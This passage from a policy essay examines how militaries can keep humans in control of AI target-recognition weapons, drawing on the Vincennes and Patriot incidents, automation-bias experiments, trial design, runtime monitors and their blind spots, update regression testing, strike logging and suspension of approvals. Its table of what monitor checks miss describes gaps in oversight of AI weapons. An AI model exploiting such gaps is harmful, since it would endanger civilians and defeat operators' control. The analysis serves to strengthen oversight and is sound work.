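In the last minute, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his display would have shown it climbing. The aircraft was at about 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, but several of the crew remembered 7,800. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his display. The captain could not see the mistake on the large screen because it could not show altitude in real time. Navy medical staff suggested that some of the crew, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, the captain judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

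The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal.

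Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and code, but people drew the wrong conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) overstates what the system did when it says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its output. As Crowe's review points out, nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was left to human judgment.

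In this case, the captain's screen did not show the most useful fact, and the officer who should have checked the reports only relayed them. A turret crew could make the same mistake if the commander approved whatever the gunner called out without looking at the picture.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado because their system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and the crew believed the classification. On 2 April, Patriots also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar (Fox News, *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*).

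The British defence minister's report on the Tornado blamed a system error and described the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and without equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet. Exercises and tests in the region had already shown the US Army that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing recommended operating the system manually. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, later concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

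The board still called Patriot a substantial success, because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Automatic operation suits such fast targets, but it was dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying.

Training operators to trust machines less would have addressed the Patriot shootings, but it might have made the Vincennes crew even readier to ignore the altitude on their displays. Teaching crews to distinguish measurements from inferences would be more useful. The Aegis system measured altitude, whereas the Patriot software inferred "anti-radar missile" from an aircraft's flight. A turret's screen could show measurements and inferences differently, so that a gunner can see that the range to an object comes from a laser and the word "tank" from a classifier.

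### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each classified ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing" or was still being tested, and whether its opinion was right.

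Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5.

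Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their 135 laboratory participants and 423 online participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember how it had been marked. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

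In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They estimate that in the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposed to be well tested as when it was supposed to be untested, but this made little difference to the civilians.

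It would be wrong to conclude that cadets have a $c$ of about 92 per cent, because the count seems to include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to switch. The paper analyses 1,592 civilian rounds, close to the 1,560 or so expected if none were excluded (702 civilians, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine possible conditions). A gunner who had already made the AI's mistake would approve the wrong target. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds has the same problem, because many of those people had probably been right from the start.

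The experiment also does not establish why the cadets did better. They had more training, but they were also all at one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier. The cadets recognised 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this skill and for knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, but the adjustment assumed a straight-line effect and could have missed the rise and fall that the 2023 study found.

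The difference between 8 and 67 per cent probably has a lot to do with whether people could check the machine's answer. The cadets could compare the picture with a guide to the aircraft's features. In the robot experiment, the only evidence was a mark that had disappeared, so participants could not look again. The figures also count different things, since the robot figure includes only disagreements. A gunner's situation is closer to the cadets' when the picture is sharp, and to the robot participants' when it shows only a few warm pixels.

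Experience does not reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem the automation had not flagged. Better software may also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a new version of the turret's software cut wrong nominations from 5 to 1 per cent, but gunners relaxed and $c$ fell from 80 to 30 per cent, the share getting through would fall only from 1 to 0.7 per cent.

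### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing the software's confidence is easy, and the cadets' results suggest that some users respond to information about reliability, but the confidence figure has to be accurate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) found that people tend to average their own view with the machine's. A gunner who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an object is a tank, and sees "94%" on the screen, would end up at 62 per cent and might fire. The Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence but was right only a quarter of the time would have badly misled such a gunner.

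Explaining the machine's output to operators has helped less than hoped. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias, which found that designs work best when they make people question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. This could plausibly happen with a turret, where a gunner may start to see a gun barrel if the screen highlights the part of a tractor that the classifier mistook for one.

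Another remedy is to hide the label until the gunner has made a judgment. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. In their own results, however, participants made a judgment first and still gave way most of the time. Even with the label hidden, the gunner has a clue, because the software chose this object for a reason. Designers could mix in some vehicles that the software rejected, but this would mean more checks. Recording the gunner's first answer is useful in any case, because it helps show how often the label changes people's minds.

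Seeded false nominations are known non-targets that the system presents as real nominations. Airport security does the same when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. In 1988, the Vincennes investigation similarly recommended that some of the drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners. Seeds keep errors from becoming so rare that gunners stop expecting them, and they measure $c$. A unit that trains with 20 nominations an hour, 2 of them seeds, will collect 100 results in 50 hours. The gun must be unable to fire during these sessions. Too many seeds could teach gunners to refuse real targets.

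A second reviewer helps only if that person judges separately. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of wrong nominations and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer hears the first one's answer, or both see the same blurred picture, the gain could be close to nothing. A second reviewer is more certain to add mistaken refusals. If either reviewer can refuse a nomination, and each independently refuses 10 per cent of real targets by mistake, together they refuse 19 per cent.

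Training gunners on the software's known failures makes sense, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 2023 study suggests that a short introduction to AI might even do harm, since people with a little background followed the AI most. Gunners probably need to see the vehicles that their own classifier gets wrong, in the kind of picture their own camera produces. An army could test this by training a randomly chosen half of its gunners and comparing them with the rest. John Hawley's experience with Patriot crews suggests that training has limits. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are very poor at monitoring an automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

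Both the experiments and the history support limiting workload. In the nine-country study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI in the harder rounds. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser on air threats also had to talk on the radio, and the investigation recommended taking the radio work away from him. A certificate should therefore limit nominations and also list which other duties the gunner may have.

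The measure with the strongest case is giving gunners information that the classifier doesn't have, along with enough time to use it. It is the only measure here that directly addresses the problem of the gunner and the classifier judging the same poor image, and it worked in the radiology experiment. Confidence scores and explanations mostly give the gunner more detail about the classifier's output.

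### A trial that measures the crew

None of these studies gives a value of $c$ for a particular turret, so the programme has to measure it. The most important choice is where the wrong nominations come from. In the experiments above, the bad advice was random, so it fell on easy cases as well as hard ones. With the vehicles in the earlier table, random false nominations would give a $c$ of 93 per cent, whereas the software's own false nominations would give 61 per cent. Testers should therefore use real false nominations collected from field trials.

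Testers need to keep wrong target nominations rare. A gunner who learns that half the nominations are wrong will examine every one, but people don't do that when 19 out of 20 are right. One possible design uses 40 gunners from ordinary units, each working four eight-hour shifts on the real display with the gun disabled. At 20 nominations an hour, with 5 per cent of them wrong, each gunner sees 8 wrong nominations in a shift. The four shifts cover each combination of two levels of rest and two time limits, and the testers vary the order. For half of the nominations, the screen hides the software's label and score.

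The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Condition | Wrong nominations rejected, label hidden | Wrong nominations rejected, label shown | Real targets refused, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, 3 minutes each | 85% | 80% | 4% |
| Rested, 10 seconds each | 74% | 60% | 7% |
| After a night without sleep, 3 minutes each | 80% | 69% | 5% |
| After a night without sleep, 10 seconds each | 66% | 45% | 10% |

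Hiding the label separates its effect from other causes of error. In the last row, gunners miss 34 per cent of the wrong nominations even without a label, because the picture is poor and they are tired and rushed. The label adds another 21 percentage points. A better camera or more sleep could reduce the 34 per cent, while a change to the screen is more likely to reduce the label's effect.

The certificate should use the row that matches how units will fight. If operators catch 45 per cent of the machine's errors ($c$), 2.75 per cent of all nominations would be wrong but still approved. That is five and a half times the share expected if operators caught nine in ten errors, and any estimate of civilian harm based on that assumption would be too low by the same factor.

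Each percentage in the two middle columns is based on 160 wrong nominations. Some gunners are more careful than others, and if the correlation within a gunner is 0.1, the 160 give about as much information as 123 independent trials. The margin of error is then roughly 6 to 9 percentage points either way, and an authority should use the lower end of each percentage's range. As with the ambulances in the assurance case, the testers also need to include many different vehicles in the false nominations.

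If a gunner does not respond in time, the turret should hold fire, and testers should count that as a refusal even if the target was real.

### From the trial to combat

Hepworth and colleagues list strains of war other than lost sleep that limit how far findings from civilian settings apply, including injuries, damaged senses, the death of a team leader and isolation from the rest of the team. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. The West Point cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course.

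Combat may not always make people less careful. In the robot experiment, participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, even though nobody could be hurt, and a real gunner may hesitate more. But the Vincennes crew, who had been warned of an attack that weekend and were already under fire, mistook an airliner for an attacker. Testers cannot make a crew believe that a slow answer will get them killed, but they can give some crews an intelligence warning of enemy armour on the road before a shift and measure whether those crews approve more tractors as targets.

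An authority could therefore accept the measured $c$ for attacks in which the crew is not in immediate danger, such as firing on a parked vehicle from a concealed position. For engagements under fire, it would be safer to assume that the gunner catches none of the software's errors, so the software would have to meet the error limit by itself. Many turrets would fail that requirement near civilian traffic. Their certificates would then have to prohibit use of the ranking there while under attack, even though crews would most want it then.

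## Monitors, updates and renewed approval after fielding

A certificate can forbid crews under attack to use the turret's target ranking near civilian traffic, but a crew in danger may use it anyway. Designers can build some of a certificate's limits into the weapon with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the AI during use and blocks it or hands over control when it crosses a set limit. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

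### How a monitor works

On the imagined loitering munition, it could work like this.

1. The AI proposes a target and passes on its label, confidence score and estimated position.
2. The monitor checks whether the object is inside the permitted area, whether its label is on the approved list and whether the score is high enough. It also checks that the sensors are working and that the picture resembles the training images.
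3. If every check passes, the proposal goes to the operator or, in the backup mode, to the guidance software.
4. If any check fails, a switch blocks the proposal and a safe fallback takes over. The munition might keep circling or fly to a disposal point. A turret could clear the ranked list and leave the gunner with an ordinary sight.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the AI. The same inputs always produce the same response, which makes the monitor much easier to test than a classifier, but it can still respond wrongly if the information it receives is inaccurate or incomplete.

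| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A target outside the line on the map | The same target, if a false satellite signal has shifted the munition's position |
| Target class | A label that is not on the approved list | A bus that the classifier has labelled "tank" |
| Confidence | A score below the minimum | A wrong label with a high score |
| Sensor health | A frozen picture or an overheated camera | A film of mud that blurs small objects |
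| Unfamiliar input | A picture very unlike the training images | A new civilian lorry that looks like an army lorry |

No monitor of this kind can determine whether an unfamiliar lorry is civilian. If simple code could do that, the weapon would not need a learned classifier. The check for unfamiliar input is usually statistical, so it also makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of vehicles of types missing from the training data and 5 per cent of all others. Among 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them of missing types, it will flag 16 of the 20, miss 4 and wrongly flag 49 others. Crews who get about three false alarms for every real one may want to switch the check off. The certificate should state who may do so, and the weapon should record each time it happens.

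The monitor, the switch and the fallback each need their own tests. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of violations, the switch works 99 per cent of the time and the fallback is safe 98 per cent of the time, together they handle about 87 per cent of violations, assuming independent failures. Testers can feed the monitor a target just outside the area, or freeze the camera picture during the final dive, rather than wait for the AI to make a mistake. They should also check that a single fault cannot disable the AI and the monitor together, which could happen if they share a processor.

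Even a simple limit, such as a line on a map that a munition must not cross, needs a safety margin. Suppose the monitor waits one second before acting, so that a brief glitch does not abort the mission, and the munition then needs two seconds to turn away. At 50 metres per second it will travel 150 metres in that time, and its position may be wrong by another 50, so the monitor would have to start its one-second wait 200 metres before the line. Limits that depend on each other are harder to set. For example, the range at which a camera can recognise a vehicle changes with rain, light and background. The guidebook calls defining a boundary from such limits and checking it in real time "a significant challenge".

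### Why an approval goes out of date

A monitor enforces the limits that an authority set at approval, but those limits may stop being safe. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) warns that AI that was ready when a force deployed it can become "un-ready" after retraining or a drift in performance.

Error rates can change after fielding, sometimes for military reasons. The enemy may weld cages onto its tanks, copy a decoy that worked last month or start moving launchers inside civilian lorries. The force that owns the weapon may also fit a new camera or add a vehicle to the target list. Civilian life changes too, and the programme's staff may not hear about it. If an aid agency buys 50 retired army lorries and paints them white, a turret's false-acceptance rate could rise sharply on roads where it used to be low.

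An expiry date on an approval would force someone to look for such changes. *ExecutiveGov*'s account of the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum mentions time-limited approvals, but only for systems whose paperwork is unfinished. A full approval could expire too, perhaps after a year or when the weapon moves to a new region. The annual review the White House ordered in June applies to the Pentagon's directive, so it would not renew the approval of any particular weapon.

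Most rules for reopening a legal review depend on a change in the weapon or its use. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, argues that such rules miss an important case, in which a fault has been in the software from the start but is discovered only later. The discovery changes the evidence behind the approval, even though the weapon and its surroundings are the same. Australia reviews modified weapons again, and Britain does so after any change in a system's use or capability. Belgium goes further and requires another evaluation if relevant new information emerges after the review. Belgium's rule is better for a learned model, because testers can try only a small part of the situations it will encounter.

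### An update that raises the average

Suppose the munition often fails to recognise armoured command vehicles with tall, box-shaped bodies. Its developers add thousands of pictures of these vehicles and retrain the classifier. They then run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 stored objects.

| Type of object | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 2,000 | 100 | 60 |
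| Ordinary civilian vehicles | 7,700 | 77 | 40 |
| Ambulances | 300 | 3 | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | 115 |

Accuracy rises from 98.2 to 98.85 per cent. The new version is better at finding targets and at rejecting cars and lorries, so a developer could honestly call it an improvement. But it misclassifies 5 per cent of ambulances as targets, up from 1 per cent, probably because many ambulances also have tall, box-shaped bodies.

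A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The testers run both versions on the same pictures of ambulances and compare the results for each one. Suppose both versions get the same 2 wrong, the old version alone gets 1 wrong, and the new version alone gets 13 wrong. If the versions were equally good, the 14 ambulances on which they differ should split roughly evenly. The chance of a split at least this bad for the new version would be about 1 in 1,100, assuming the pictures are independent, so the authority should reject the update.

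Testing on 30 ambulances might not have revealed the problem. If its true error rate were 5 per cent, the new version would have a 21 per cent chance of making no errors on them.

After retraining, the authority could require that errors on each protected class do not increase, and have a person examine every new error. Forbidding all new errors would be too strict, because retraining nearly always changes which objects a model gets wrong, even when it improves on every type of object. Each mistake made in the field should also be added to the regression set, which an independent tester should hold.

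Testers need to repeat the ranking and monitor tests as well, because retraining can shift confidence scores without changing any labels. If the new version gives real tanks 0.88 where the old one gave 0.92, a monitor with a minimum score of 0.9 will block them all. If scores shift upwards, the same minimum will let more doubtful objects through.

### Which changes need another review

Requiring a full review of every update would leave soldiers with software that the enemy had already learned to fool, but accepting every update without review would soon make the original approval meaningless. A change policy, written before the weapon enters service, could look like this.

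| Change to the munition | Review |
|---|---|
| An identical replacement camera that passes its usual checks; a translated menu | None, but the unit records it |
| Retraining on the same target types; a new confidence threshold; ranking weights outside the tested range | Partial: regression tests on every protected class, ranking tests on whole scenes, monitor tests and a short field trial |
| A new target type; a different kind of sensor; use in towns; attacks without an operator's approval | Full: engineering, safety and legal review, with new field trials |

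The level of review should depend on how an update changes the system's rankings, not on how much code it changes. A supposedly minor update should get the next stricter review if it changes the first-ranked object in many test scenes. The authority's own engineers should decide whether a change is significant enough for stricter review, since the developer benefits from the shorter route. The counter-drone rule against repeating a safety review without a "material change" also depends on judging how significant a change is.

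Small updates can also add up. Suppose an update needs a full review only if it raises the ambulance error rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten updates could then take the rate from 1 to 3 per cent without a full review. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full review.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review, the top level of renewed approval, for a substantially different version of an autonomous weapon. The same applies to an existing non-autonomous weapon converted into an autonomous one. A programme that adds a backup mode through a software update therefore cannot rely on the weapon's earlier status, even if the hardware is identical. A written change policy would help most in deciding what counts as "substantially" different, which the directive leaves to judgment.

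The partial review has to be fast to be useful. A computer can run the regression tests overnight, and the field trial might take a week on a prepared range. This is possible only if the army can run and inspect the model. Browne and Bailey recommend checking that contracts include the necessary data rights, so that a force does not end up with a model it cannot update or examine. They also call for version control, which lets units return to an earlier version if an update fails.

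### Why these weapons should not learn in use

All of this assumes a model that changes only when developers release a new version, but some models keep learning after deployment. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook says that such systems are not yet widespread, and gives the example of a driverless vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. That might help the vehicle in a forest but leave it unable to cross a ploughed field.

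According to the guidebook, learning in use could be a significant military advantage against an enemy who adapts quickly, while a static system behaves predictably. Kwik adds that modifying individual weights does not fundamentally alter how a model behaves, so the common worry that any change to the weights invalidates the model's legal review is often overstated.

The objections are much stronger for choosing targets, though. Test results apply only to the model that was tested. If 100 turrets each learned overnight, there would be 100 different models by morning, and no range could give each one a field trial. The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces most of what the model learned in its original training. The model is especially likely to forget rare but important situations. A turret that sees tanks every day and an ambulance once a month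 could gradually lose the ability to recognise the ambulance.

Someone would also need to label which of the turret's answers were right. The gunner is the obvious person to do this, but gunners approve some of the software's mistakes. If a tired gunner approves a tractor as a target, the model will treat it as a confirmed target and become more likely to nominate the next tractor. Dummies parked by the enemy could cause errors in the same way.

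Homeland Security News Wire also notes that responsibility for an error could be hard to assign among the commander, the operator, the developers and the certifying authority. A model that changes itself after approval makes this harder because no official has signed for the version that fired, whereas at least one has signed for a fixed version.

An authority should therefore forbid models that classify and rank targets from learning while in use. Forces can still collect pictures in the field, retrain the model at a base, test it and send out a new fixed version. This is slower, but a partial review that takes two weeks would limit the delay. The ban need not cover ordinary adjustments within tested limits, such as correcting for the camera's temperature.

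### What to record about each strike

If the munition destroys a tractor by mistake, the wreckage will not show why, and each possible cause needs a different remedy. If the munition labelled the tractor "tank" with a score of 0.93, the classifier is at fault. If it labelled a tank correctly and then hit the tractor beside it, the tracking or guidance failed. The operator may also have overridden an alarm from the monitor, or had only four seconds to decide.

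Investigators would need at least:

- the versions of the model, monitor and target library, with the ranking weights and other settings;
- the sensor data, including the pictures that the operator saw;
- the label, score and rank of every candidate, including those the software rejected;
- the result of each monitor check, the munition's calculated position and the state of the radio link;
- what the operator did and when.

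Kwik compares such logs to airliners' flight recorders and to the Aegis recordings that revealed the Vincennes crew's mistakes. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon now requires software development records, but these would not show what a munition's sensors detected over a particular field.

A munition destroys its recorder on impact, so it has to transmit the record first. Sending one 100-kilobyte picture a second, with the scores, takes less than 1 megabit per second. Jamming can interrupt the transmission, which may also reveal the munition's position. An authority should count the missing record as a disadvantage of any mode in which the munition attacks without a link, because mistakes made in that mode will be the hardest to find.

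Refused nominations deserve the same care as strikes. If gunners refuse the same type of van 30 times in a month, the programme has found a fault before anyone is hurt. Units will report such cases only if reporting is easy and does not count against them. The same would be true of the repository of near misses proposed in the Senate committee's defence bill.

### Learning from the first accidents

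Kwik's paper describes a hypothetical autonomous drone that has passed an extensive review, including tests with clothing typical of the region. During a month-long operation, drones of this model kill several civilians because the software misreads a traditional clothing pattern from one angle. Several platoons see similar errors, but each treats its own as an isolated accident.

Someone has to pool misidentification reports across units, because reports from one unit may well look like bad luck. If a platoon would normally expect 0.2 misidentifications a month, the chance of at least one is 18 per cent, so its commander can infer little from a single case. But if ten platoons report ten cases between them in a month, when the expected total is two, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000.

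To prevent such accidents from recurring, Kwik proposes "iterative assessment", which has two parts. Lawyers treat the legal review as provisional after fielding and revise it as evidence arrives from operations. Meanwhile, units track harm to civilians, share reports with each other and their superiors, and act on them before the formal review is updated. Kwik presents this as good practice and does not claim the law already requires it.

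Commanders would usually have to act without knowing the cause. In the drone example, one commander might stop using the weapon, another might launch it only after reconnaissance had found no local civilians in the area, and a third might use it only for defence in places without civilians. Kwik considers all three reasonable. It would be unreasonable to keep flying the drone wherever nobody seemed to be wearing distinctive clothing, because the clothing is only a guess at the cause. The reports show that the drone misidentifies local people, so the precaution has to cover all of them.

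The proposal depends on armies looking for civilian harm, which they often do badly. Kwik cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that American assessments after attacks were often slow and incomplete. Most focused on whether the attack had achieved its military aim, and they rarely covered the effect on civilians. KJZZ reports that officials on six of the ten AI projects surveyed by the Government Accountability Office had identified risks in operational use, but that some did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

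Funding decisions could make this worse. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter about Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. The Pentagon will decide which systems to expand or cut based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combat reveals faults that a test range cannot. But if the Pentagon measures performance by the number of vehicles destroyed, a munition that also hits tractors could win more funding than a more selective one.

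The main objection to iterative assessment is that its lessons come from harm to civilians. Kwik accepts that some first accidents may be unavoidable, and that a formal review would probably take longer than the month in which the drones in his hypothetical killed people. He compares the process with drug certification, where regulators also revise their judgments as evidence arrives. But patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part and may benefit from it, unlike the people in the drone's path. Human Rights Watch objects to battlefield learning for much the same reason.

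Kwik's best reply is that every new weapon has unknown faults, and that an army that ignores the first accident will cause a second. This is a convincing reason to keep reassessing a weapon once it is in service, but it doesn't justify fielding the weapon earlier.

An army can also find many of the common faults before the software can hurt anyone. Turrets could run the new classifier in the background on real patrols, recording what it would have nominated while gunners use their ordinary sights. Munitions could fly over the same region with harmless payloads. In Kwik's example, these trials might well have exposed the clothing pattern, since several platoons encountered it within a month. They would still miss rarer faults.

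### Suspending and withdrawing approval

When a serious fault appears in service, an authority can restrict the weapon to fewer places or tasks, suspend its use during an investigation, or withdraw its approval. The authority should decide in advance what triggers each response, because people will be under pressure to explain away the evidence after an accident.

Some triggers are simple, such as a confirmed attack on an ambulance, a monitor that failed to block a target outside the permitted area, or signs of tampering with the training data. Others are statistical. The turret's certificate allows wrong nominations of fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. If one turret wrongly nominates 3 of the first 500 it sees, that justifies an investigation, because a turret at the permitted limit would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of making three or more such errors. But among 100 turrets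 at that limit, one or two would reach the trigger by chance. The authority should therefore combine the reports from all the turrets before suspending the whole fleet on statistics alone. These counts also leave out any wrong nomination that a gunner approved and nobody checked afterwards.

Any commander should be able to stop using the ranking at once, without having to prove the cause, but only the authority should be able to restore it. The test for restoring it should be demanding, since one surprising fault may signal others. Kwik gives the example of a headquarters program, based on a language model, that becomes less accurate when officers type urgently. Telling officers to avoid certain words might fix the known problem, but the program might also react to anger or desperation. Kwik would withdraw it until testers had tried a range of emotional cues.

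Suspension reduces military capability, but designers can limit the loss by making it possible to switch off one function at a time. A turret's gun and sight still work without its target ranking, and the munition can lose its backup mode and keep the mode in which an operator picks the target. An air-defence gun that depends on its software for nearly every step is harder to suspend, because the base may have nothing else to stop an incoming missile. Its certificate should specify a replacement or a reduced mode in advance.

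A suspension also has to reach every copy of the weapon, including munitions already in storage near the front and those sold abroad. A seller that finds that its munition mistakes ambulances for command vehicles may not want to tell its customers, so a buyer's contract should require the seller to disclose such faults and give the buyer the right to see the evidence.
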